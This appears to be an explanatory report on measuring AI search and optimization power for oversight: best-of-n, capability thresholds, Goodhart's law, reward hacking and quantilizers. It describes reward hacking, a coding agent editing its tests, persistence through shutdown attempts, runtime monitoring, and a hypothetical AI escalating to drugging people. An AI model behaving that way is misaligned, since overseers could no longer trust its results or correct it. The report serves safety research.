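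His results are good evidence that training compute still helps to identify the most capable models, but weaker evidence that models below a threshold are safe. A less trained model is dangerous once it can help someone do serious harm, even if it is still behind the leading models. More inference compute can bring it to that level, even if inference compute is a poor substitute for training compute. The levelling-off may also depend on the test. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

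Cost limits how far users can exploit this, but that limit appears to be weakening. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests falls about 73-fold a year. Cheap inference also makes it cheaper to generate training data, so he finds Ord's argument about training harder to dismiss, although public data do not show whether developers are running the full cycle.

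Another defence is that a legal threshold only has to determine who must test their models, and the test results can then determine the safeguards. This works for models above the threshold, but the law needs another way to cover models below it. Under the EU Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is under 10^25 operations. In both cases, the choice of safeguards then depends on the quality of the capability tests.

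### What a score has to state about search

A capability score is usable for setting safeguards only if the developer publishes the search behind it: the tokens and money spent per attempt, the number of attempts and submissions, how evaluators chose the answer to score, whether the model was told if its answers were correct, and what tools and harness it had. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques such as best-of-n, though it judged the risk of having substantially underestimated capabilities to be low.

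McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. Most usefully, this shows whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. If it was, the score is only a lower bound, and a score below a dangerous level at that budget is weak evidence that the model cannot reach that level. OpenAI partly does this by comparing Astra with its predecessor on output tokens. Astra used far fewer on the newer test of attacks, so the same budget also allows more attempts.

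The threshold should also specify how many attempts a model gets or how much it can spend. OpenAI's conditions for Critical capability require a model to work without human help but set no limit on attempts or cost, so it is unclear whether a model qualifies if one run in 10,000 produces a working attack. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is clearer on this point. One way to meet it is for models to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

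Some thresholds imply a budget by describing who would use the model. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons assumes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, one million dollars would buy 100,000 attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens each. AISI gave each model five attempts per cyber task. Extra attempts would probably help less in biology than in hacking because biological work is harder to check, but evaluators cannot test near that scale. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget performance from cheaper runs. Until those predictions are reliable, developers need a safety margin between the highest score they measure and the score that would require stronger safeguards.

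After release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can cap each customer's search at the largest budget it tested, and test again before raising the cap. It cannot enforce a cap on copies that people have downloaded. On its own servers, the developer can also make some checks grow with use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that run on every token the model generates and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use more computation. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors. A search that runs ten times as long therefore gets about ten times as much monitoring, even though the model's capability classification stays the same.

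## Measuring how much a system optimizes

A developer that caps its customers' searches needs a unit for the cap. Tokens and attempts measure how much searching a system does, but they are a poor guide to the result, since 10,000 attempts can all fail and a single attempt can succeed by luck. Optimization power is meant to measure the result on a scale that applies to any system, which would let an overseer compare a chess engine with a coding agent. The formula is short and works fairly well for best-of-n, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that acts in the world.

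### Improbability in bits

Most later work starts from a measure that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in a blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of all the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. Add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good as the one that happened, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

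optimization power = −log₂(baseline probability of doing at least this well)

Suppose there are eight routes for a delivery, and a driver choosing at random would be equally likely to take each. The shortest route scores 3 bits, because a random choice does that well one time in eight. The second shortest scores 2 bits, because two of the eight routes are at least as good. The longest scores 0. Each extra bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance, so a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits.

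A high score means that a result was hard to find, not that it is valuable. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better, and concludes that nobody needs to fear this AI.

The measure also doesn't depend on how a system reached its result. For the hard bug in the earlier examples, three attempts in 1,000 pass the tests. If the ranking puts every passing fix above every failing one, and the baseline is a single attempt by the model, a passing fix scores −log₂(0.003), or 8.4 bits, whether it was the first attempt or the 900th. Scoring the search itself requires averaging over the results it might produce, which is how *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) defines the optimization power of an action.

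### Best-of-n on two scales

For best-of-n, this average can be calculated exactly. If the baseline is the model's single answers, ranked by the scorer, and ties are rare, one random answer scores 1 nat on average. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The scores of random answers are distributed like the lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at random after an average of one year, so the best of n answers corresponds to the last of n bulbs to fail. The first failure takes 1/n of a year on average, the next takes another 1/(n−1), and so on, until the last remaining bulb takes a full year. The expected score is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats, the nth harmonic number. For n = 16, this is 3.38 nats, or 4.9 bits.

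Machine-learning researchers more often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the search shifts the distribution of answers. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier the search makes an answer, averaged over the answers the search returns. In best-of-n, an answer that beats a share u of the baseline answers becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. If every returned answer were at the very top of the baseline, each would be n times as likely and the average would be ln n. Returned answers usually fall a little short of the top, which lowers the average by (n−1)/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n nats. For n = 16, that is 1.84 nats, or 2.6 bits.

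| Candidates drawn (n) | Expected Yudkowsky score (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 16.7 | 14.4 |

The first row shows a flaw in Yudkowsky's measure as a measure of search. With n = 1 the system has not searched, yet it scores 1.4 bits on average, because the zero point is the worst possible outcome and a random draw nearly always beats that. A draw from the middle of the ranking scores 1 bit, and lucky draws pull the average higher. The divergence is zero at n = 1 because it compares the answers with what the model would have produced without searching.

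Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) describes the same problem and compares it to voltage, where only the difference between two points is meaningful. It proposes subtracting the starting state's score from the final state's. If the starting state is a single draw, the score for best-of-16 falls to 3.4 bits, still more than the divergence. The choice of measure hardly matters when comparing two long searches, because the gap between the unadjusted score and the divergence settles at about 2.3 bits. Going from 3 attempts to 1,000 adds 8.2 bits to the score and 7.9 to the divergence.

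Both scales are logarithmic, so doubling the search adds at most about one bit. This could mislead an overseer, because going from 3 attempts to 1,000 looks like a modest increase in bits, but in the earlier example it raised the share of wrong fixes reaching the user from about 1% to about 33%.

### Limits of the divergence

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula for the divergence, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. More samples make the better output almost certain, but that can only double its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, even though the formula's value keeps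 growing with n.

The formula also overestimates the divergence for software tests that return only a pass or a fail. For the hard bug, the true divergence at 1,000 attempts is about 7.7 bits, and the formula gives 8.5. At a million attempts, the formula gives 18.5 bits, but the true figure can't exceed 8.4 because further attempts change nothing once a fix has passed.

The divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives upper limits for several versions, using the same reduction to random lifetimes. If the average is taken over the model's original answers instead of the selected ones, the upper limit becomes n − 1 − ln n nats. For best-of-16, that is 17.6 bits instead of 2.6. A regulation that set a threshold in bits would have to specify which version it used.

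A more serious problem arises when an overseer compares different methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against a learned scorer in two ways, by best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples and by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence for a similar effect, and they conclude that divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which raises the divergence without optimizing anything, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal and add little divergence. The two methods matched more closely when optimization was measured by the score being maximized, though scores from different scorers cannot be compared.

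The divergence remains useful within one method. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses it to measure "optimization effort". In the paper's model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a divergence of K nats can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). This limit is 1.9 standard deviations for best-of-16 and 3.4 for best-of-1,000. A second limit depends on how many human comparisons went into building the scorer. Once the search reaches that limit, more divergence cannot raise real quality any further and may do harm, for reasons the next section explains.

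### Robustness instead of improbability

A single lucky pass on the hard bug scores 8.4 bits, even though another attempt would almost certainly fail. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, avoids crediting luck by considering how reliably a system reaches its target instead of how unlikely that target is. On this definition, an optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

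Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If somebody overwrites the guess mid-run, the next steps correct for the change, and the program still reaches the same answer given enough time. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Similarly, if somebody removes a few walls overnight from a house under construction, builders with a blueprint put them back in the morning. Both systems can recover only from some changes. The builders, for example, could not recover from losing all their materials.

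Flint suggests three respects in which optimizing systems differ, though the definition does not produce a single number. Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. Duality is how clearly one can separate the part doing the optimizing from the part it acts on. The separation is easy for a robot moving a vase and almost impossible for a growing tree. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would send the system to a different target. Best-of-n is highly retargetable, because a developer need only replace the scoring script. It is also fairly robust, since losing half of 1,000 candidates midway would lower the expected score by only about 1 bit.

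Robustness is a useful measure for an overseer because it can be tested without a baseline. An evaluator can revoke a password, delete a file or block a website, then see whether the agent still reaches its goal. This test works just as well when nobody can count the agent's attempts.

However, the definition also covers systems that do no search. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system, because it gets there from anywhere on the slopes and a push only delays it. Flint accepts this and calls it weak optimization, since a barrier would stop the ball, while a robot built to get the ball down would lift it over. Measured strength then depends on which disturbances the evaluator tries. A count of absorbed disturbances would treat recovering from a missing file, which is usually welcome, the same as recovering from an attempt to switch the system off, which is not. The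 section on self-directed pursuit covers whether an agent persists through obstacles like a shutdown attempt.

### Selection and control

The ball and the sampler are so different that the word "optimization" may cover two different processes. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, argues this in *Selection vs Control* (2019). In selection, a process tries many options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one of them, and only that output matters. In control, a process follows a single path and corrects its course as information comes in. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot try many paths and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects which turns remain possible.

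A baseline for measuring optimization is easier to find for selection than for control. In selection, an evaluator can list the options, see explicitly how they are scored, and compare the output with a random pick. A controller takes only one path, so an evaluator has to imagine the others, decide how likely each would have been without the controller, and often guess the controller's goal. Demski calls the first situation fairly objective and the second very subjective.

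Many systems are both selectors and controllers. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game through and cannot take a move back, but it chooses each move by selection. It succeeds as a selector if it finds moves that its own evaluation rates highly, and as a controller if it wins, so it can succeed as one and fail as the other. An agent with an inaccurate model of the world could therefore search very effectively within that model and still achieve little in the world.

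Demski looks for a sharper line between selection and control but doesn't quite find one. The quality of feedback doesn't separate them, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Whether earlier choices affect later ones doesn't separate them either. A gambler choosing among slot machines whose odds never change can try any machine at any time, as in selection, but loses money on every bad pull, and Demski counts this as control. The best candidate is whether the intermediate attempts have consequences of their own, but evolution fits this badly because it is clearly selection even though every attempt is a living organism.

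The most useful distinction for oversight is between selection, in which a system generates candidates that can be discarded without consequence, and control, in which its attempts affect the world as it makes them. A coding agent that tries 1,000 fixes in an isolated container is doing something close to selection. A research agent with internet access is a controller, because even the attempts it abandons affect other people. Isolation therefore makes an agent easier to measure as well as safer, since an overseer can count its attempts and discard them.

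### Six conditions and what they leave over

A better formula might still remove some of these difficulties. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the second-best outcome scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or far worse. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another. Economists represent this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The unit and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a good measure should give the same result whichever unit and zero point are used.

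Their first attempt compared every outcome with the worst one. It failed because anyone could drive the score towards zero by adding an imaginary catastrophe to the set of outcomes, even one with no chance of happening. In a follow-up later in 2023, they stated six formal conditions they wanted a measure to meet. The measure takes as inputs the baseline, the distribution of outcomes that an action leads to, and the utility function.

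1. Small changes in any of these produce only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero. (Expected utility is the average utility, weighted by probability.)
5. Of two actions, the one with higher expected utility scores higher.
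6. An action that picks at random between two others scores the weighted average of their scores.

Each criterion looks reasonable, but Yudkowsky's measure meets only the second, third and sixth. In the paper's example of how it fails the fifth, three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3, and the other is a coin flip between the worst and the best, for an expected utility of 2. Yudkowsky's measure gives the gamble 0.79 bits and the safe action only 0.58, even though the gamble has the lower expected utility.

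They then proved that very little can satisfy all six. The sixth condition means that the score of an action must be the average of a score for each outcome. The fifth means that these outcome scores must rank every possible gamble exactly as the utilities do. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers that agree on every gamble can differ only in their unit and their zero point. The fourth condition fixes the zero point at the baseline's expected utility. All that remains is the choice of unit:

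score = (expected utility with the action − expected utility of the baseline) ÷ some unit

Any measure that meets the six conditions is the gain in expected utility, expressed in some unit. The proof allows the unit to depend on the baseline and the preferences, so somebody might still find an interesting way to choose it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard the result as moderately strong evidence that at least one condition must be dropped.

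Following a suggestion from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, they drop the sixth condition and define a score that meets the other five. They use the KL divergence from the baseline as a neutral measure of how much an action disturbs the world. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high. If the action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the original level. For example, if a good outcome has a 50% chance by default, an action that raises the chance to 75% scores 0.2 bits, and one that raises it to 90% scores 0.7 bits. An action that made the good outcome certain would score infinity, because they put the baseline first in the divergence, the order that also gave the larger figure for best-of-16.

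Garrabrant's measure is designed to ignore actions that weren't needed to achieve the result. This makes sense for measuring skill but is awkward for oversight. Suppose two research agents cut a product's cost by the same amount, but one also floods 500 suppliers with false enquiries, which an overseer would want to know about. If the company's preferences concern only cost, both agents get the same score, because the smallest disturbance that would have achieved the saving is the same for both.

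The fifth condition is also doubtful for this purpose. An agent that finds a cheaper supplier may save more money than one that breaks into a competitor's network to copy its designs. The condition then requires the first agent to score higher, even though the second did something much harder and far more alarming. The defense that only useful optimization deserves credit doesn't help here, because an overseer is not trying to assign credit.

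### A ranking, a baseline and a boundary

Yudkowsky offered the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with, and did not expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems. An overseer who wanted to use it would have to settle three questions before a score in bits would be meaningful.

A result's score depends on how outcomes are ranked. A wrong fix that passes the tests scores 8.4 bits if fixes are ranked by test results, but 0 if they are ranked by whether the bug is really fixed, since it then ties for last place with every other failure. An overseer who cannot already tell good fixes from bad ones can use only the first ranking. That score may still be useful, because it shows how hard the search has optimized for the proxy, passing tests. But the overseer must write the ranking down before the run, because any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if someone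 decides afterwards that it was the one they wanted. The research agent told to make a product cheaper has no complete ranking, because its brief gives no way to weigh savings against broken contracts or angry suppliers. Yudkowsky suggests inferring an unknown ranking from part of a system's behaviour and testing it on the rest, but this requires observing a lot of behaviour.

The baseline is harder to define. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. To score the driver, one compares the arrival with what random turns would have achieved. Demski objects that the visitor does not believe the turns are random. The visitor expects to reach the airport whichever way the car turns, because the driver is competent. To get the baseline,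 the visitor has to set aside their beliefs about the driver and keep all their others, which requires already knowing which part of the world is the driver. The measure therefore cannot discover agents, and Demski considers it a check to run after someone has located one.

Developers know where their AI system is, but they still have to choose a baseline to replace it with, and the score depends on that choice. If the baseline for the assistant that makes single payments is a transfer to a random account out of a million, a correct payment scores 19.9 bits, more than the expected score for the best of 60,000 coding attempts, even though the assistant only followed an instruction. If the baseline is the same assistant making one attempt, the payment scores about zero, which fits the fact that the assistant did not search.

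For a rule about active search, the natural baseline is the same model without the search, which the best-of-n calculations already use. The drawback is that the score falls as the model improves. If a better model could fix the hard bug half the time on its first attempt, a passing fix would score 1 bit instead of 8.4. Optimization power on this baseline measures only what the search adds, so it cannot replace a capability threshold for a strong model that gives a hazardous answer on its first attempt.

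Where we draw a system's boundary determines whose optimization counts and over what period. The discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* reaches the view that a score belongs to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply. An exhaustive search that runs for ten minutes is then a different system from the same search running for ten years, and has a different score. Yudkowsky raises a related puzzle about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers optimized once, but the machine has to optimize again in each game. Winning 100 independent games counts for 100 times as many bits as winning one, so a limit on optimization has to specify whether it applies per game or per year.

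People outside the system can add to the search too. A developer who runs the coding agent on 20 nights, with 1,000 candidates each night, and keeps the best fix overall has searched 20,000 candidates. The expected score rises from 10.8 bits to 15.1, though no single run exceeded 1,000 candidates. A measurement limited to one run would leave out this added search, as well as any added by a script that restarts the agent whenever it stops.

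For best-of-n, an overseer can settle all three matters in a few lines. The expected score then follows from n, so a rule might as well state n, which everyone understands. Bits would be most valuable for agents whose attempts nobody can count, but choosing a baseline for those agents takes judgement. In the payment example, two reasonable people could differ by 20 bits.

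## Why a harder search favours unintended solutions

In best-of-n, the amount of search is set by n, the number of candidates, so an overseer can read it directly. Extra candidates can improve the result, but they can also make it more likely that the result scores well for the wrong reason. Whether a larger n calls for stricter checks depends on both effects.

### The winner's curse

The winner's curse, in which the top-scoring candidate tends to be overrated, occurs even if the scorer is right on average. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives a simple example. An analyst estimates the values of three options, all worth exactly zero, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With 16 options the expected shortfall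 is 1.77, and with 1,000 it is 3.24.

Searching gains nothing in that example because the candidates are equally good. Suppose instead that true quality varies between candidates as much as the scorer's errors do, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. With 16 candidates, the highest score is 2.5 above average, and the true quality of that candidate is 1.25 above average. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search produces a more overrated winner, but also a better one.

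The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average, and to shrink unreliable estimates more. A later blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole group of options to judge each one. In the example with 1,000 candidates, halving every score gives an unbiased forecast of the winner's quality but doesn't change which candidate wins, because the order stays the same. The correction can change the order only if the scorer is less reliable on some candidates than on others, and somebody knows which ones.

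### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start using it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

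The regressional variant is the winner's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this variant the easiest to handle because the Bayesian discount corrects for it.

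In the extremal variant, the search reaches candidates unlike any on which people checked the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict damage. A learned scorer can fail similarly. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), such a scorer may be accurate on typical answers, but a larger n selects more atypical ones, which can score highly because of their formatting or other surface patterns. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Good results from a search over 16 candidates are therefore weak evidence about the same search over 10,000.

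Yu and colleagues address this by lowering the scores of atypical answers. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal representation of ordinary answers, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unlike those the scorer normally handles. Unlike a uniform discount, this changes the order of the candidates. The method substantially reduced reward hacking in their tests, though it can also penalize a good answer for being unusual.

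The harm from a long search also depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the distribution of these errors determines whether optimizing a proxy too hard is useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form). Suppose a scorer is usually wrong by a point or two, but one answer in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 1,000 points. A search over 16 candidates will almost never include an answer that triggers the bug, but a search over 100,000 will almost certainly return one. That answer will be no better on average than a single attempt if the bug is unrelated to quality, and worse if the bug mostly affects bad answers.

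The causal variant needs much less searching. It occurs when someone acts on the proxy, or on something that connects it to the goal, and the proxy stops tracking the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which improves the measure without the students learning any more. Similarly, a coding agent can edit the tests, which takes only one attempt if it has permission to change them.

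In the adversarial variant, a second party with its own goals responds to the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. Gui's coding models, which had learned to look for leaked repairs, did something similar.

Limiting the amount of search therefore helps mainly against regressional and extremal failures. What an agent can access matters more for causal failures, and its training matters more for learned shortcuts like the one Gui found.

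### How much more likely a bad outcome becomes

Best-of-n makes a bad outcome at most n times as likely as a single attempt does, whatever the scorer. Let p be the chance that a single attempt is bad, in whatever sense the overseer cares about. Best-of-n returns one of the n candidates it drew, so it can return a bad one only if at least one of them is bad. The chance of that is at most n × p, because the chance that any of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

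How close it comes to that limit depends on where the bad candidates fall in the ranking. If bad candidates always score highest, one wins whenever the n candidates include any. All n are acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a bad result is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If badness is unrelated to the score, the chance stays at p. The table uses p = 1 in 10,000 and adds an intermediate case, where the bad candidates are spread evenly through the top 1% of scores.

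| Candidates (n) | Bad ones always score highest | Bad ones spread through the top 1% | Badness unrelated to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |

In the middle case, one in 100 candidates in the top 1% is bad. Once the search is large enough that its winner reliably comes from that group, the chance of a bad result is 1%, and further searching doesn't change it.

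The danger therefore depends on the scorer as well as on the amount of search. A scorer that always ranked bad candidates last would make a large search safer than a single attempt. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) reports that, in practice, best-of-n is often almost perfectly accurate with a perfect scorer but much less accurate with an imperfect one. Even with an imperfect scorer, the correct answer is often the most likely winner, so the paper proposes returning the answer that would win most often across many searches. This works only for tasks with a definite final answer, where different attempts can agree.

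The hard bug from the earlier examples is close to the worst case. Going from one attempt to 1,000 raised the chance of a wrong fix that passes the tests from 0.2% to about 63%, a roughly 320-fold increase. On the tests, these wrong fixes score as high as correct ones and higher than all other attempts.

The n-times limit applies only when the attempts are independent draws from a fixed model. An agent that learns from its failures may become more likely to try something harmful as it runs out of ordinary options. In that case, if p is the probability of harm on its first attempt, n × p underestimates the risk.

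The calculation also assumes that rejected candidates have no effect, which is false for an agent whose attempts are actions in the world. In that case, if the attempts are independent, the figures for the worst scorer apply to every scorer. For the research agent with internet access, a better scorer would improve the final answer but would not undo any harm the attempts had caused.

Applying the limit requires an estimate of p, which is difficult to get for rare outcomes. If a failure happens once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who ran 1,000 single attempts would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If a customer then ran a search with 10,000 candidates and a scorer that favoured the failure, the search would return it 63% of the time.

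### Choosing at random from the top

A search can consider many candidates without always taking the one with the highest score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the quantilizer, a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer takes options from a baseline distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

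A quantilizer chooses only from the top fraction of options, which holds a share q of the baseline's probability. This multiplies the probability of each option in that fraction by 1/q, so no outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline. The expected harm from relying on the quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of relying on the baseline when q is 10%, and at most 100 times when q is 1%. Taylor showed that no other method with the same limit on expected harm does better on the proxy.

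With the worst scorer from the table and 10,000 candidates, best-of-n returns a bad candidate 63% of the time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best 100 returns one only 1% of the time, and so does one that picks from the best 10,000 out of a million. The risk here depends on how narrowly the search selects, not on the number of candidates, so a rule that counted only candidates would treat a quantilizer and best-of-n alike. The drawback is that a quantilizer limits good outcomes too. If one attempt in 1,000 fixes a hard bug, a quantilizer with q = 1% will deliver that fix at most 10% of the time, even with a perfect scorer.

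Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets out what the guarantee requires. Suppose the proxy leaves out some costs but no benefits, and these hidden costs average k under the baseline. A quantilizer's true performance is then, on average, at least

average proxy score of the top fraction − k/q

A smaller q raises both the first term and the possible penalty. The guarantee no longer holds if what the proxy leaves out could be arbitrarily good or bad, because large hidden benefits could offset large hidden costs in the baseline's average.

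Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores, using human demonstrations as the baseline. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to stay upright and move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. A system trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing system on all three tasks. Compared with simple imitation of the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 1% did much better on the robot task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two.

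A quantilizer's main weakness is that its safety depends on the baseline. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster once in 100 decisions, a limit of 100 times that rate rules out nothing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises this problem for language models. A model that can imitate very capable agents can also imitate deceptive ones, and its outputs aren't guaranteed to be about as safe as normal human actions. One reply in the discussion is that quantilizers were meant to be a safer choice than other kinds of system when the baseline is already safe, not to make such models safer.

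MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the possible increases in likelihood multiply across decisions. If an agent picks ten actions in a row, each from the top 10%, a particular sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the baseline. A harmful plan with many steps could therefore become much more likely even though each step looks only mildly selective.

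### How average quality changes with n

The n-times limit concerns the chance of one kind of outcome, whereas Khalaf and colleagues study the average true reward, meaning the real quality of the answers that a search returns. They prove that, as selection strengthens, this average either moves in one direction or changes direction once. The proof assumes that the candidates are independent draws from a fixed model, that no two have the same proxy score, and that the true reward has upper and lower limits. It also requires stronger selection to shift probability steadily towards higher-scoring answers, which best-of-n does.

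This allows four patterns for average true reward. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall (which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward hacking"), or fall and then rise (which they call "reward grokking").

A scorer can produce the hacking pattern even if it ranks most answers correctly. Suppose quality rises evenly with the score, from 0 at the bottom of the ranking to 0.95 at the 95th percentile, and then drops evenly to 0 at the very top. A single attempt has an average quality of 0.48. Average quality peaks at 0.72 when the scorer picks the best of 6 attempts, then falls to 0.63 for the best of 16 and 0.19 for the best of 100. With more than 30 attempts, the scorer's pick is worse on average than a single attempt.

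In the fourth pattern, the risk of choosing a faulty fix rises and then falls as n grows, which is a bigger problem for a rule that tightens steadily with n. Suppose 60% of a model's fixes crash at once and do no harm, 39% run but have a hidden fault, and 1% are correct. The scorer ranks the crashes lowest, the faulty fixes in the middle and the correct ones highest. A single attempt is faulty 39% of the time. The best of 5 is faulty 87% of the time, because five attempts usually include a fix that runs but seldom a correct one. The best of 100 is faulty 37% of the time, and the best of 1,000 almost never. A rule based only on n would check the best of 1,000 most strictly, even though it is the safest of these searches.

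As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 30th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is 0.60 for a single attempt, 0.72 for the best of 2, 0.05 for the best of 50 and 0.63 for the best of 1,000. It rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true reward itself has at most one turning point along the proxy ranking, as in the previous two examples.

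The corrected version of Khalaf and colleagues' "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem shows that hacking is one of four possible patterns, not that it is inevitable. To predict which one will occur, a developer has to know how true quality varies with the proxy score, especially near the top of the ranking.

They also suggest that the developer find the best n by obtaining true ratings for a sample of answers, perhaps from a more expensive scorer, and calculating where the average true rating stops improving. This is useful if the ratings are trustworthy and the curve has only one peak. In the example with two turning points, the method could settle on 2 candidates, even though the average approaches 1 in a very large search.

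### More draws or more options

All of these results involve drawing more candidates from the same set of options. If every option in the set is acceptable, p is zero, and n × p stays at zero however long the search runs. The chess engine is like this, because it can output only legal moves.

Giving a system new options, unlike giving it more attempts, can change p. A coding agent in a container with no network connection cannot break into a competitor's server even in a million attempts, but with a connection it might do so on its first. The n-times limit does not help to compare these cases, because the chance was zero without the connection. An overseer therefore has to estimate p again whenever the agent gets a new tool or permission, or a more capable model that can find methods the old one could not.

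Yudkowsky's idea of the "nearest unblocked strategy" explains why blocking bad options one by one tends to fail. The entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first, the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it gains the option of giving people heroin, so the programmers penalize that. Its next plan uses cocaine. The programmers penalize every known drug, and the AI starts to plan research into a new one. Later, it plans to pay humans to give people the drug, and then to run an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Each penalty removes one plan and leaves a similar plan as the highest-scoring option.

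The argument depends on three conditions. The system must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, so that a close substitute for a blocked option also scores well. The options must be too complicated for anyone to list all the substitutes. And the criterion must be an incomplete statement of what people want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer can check every square. Chess meets the second but fails the third, because its rules define winning completely.

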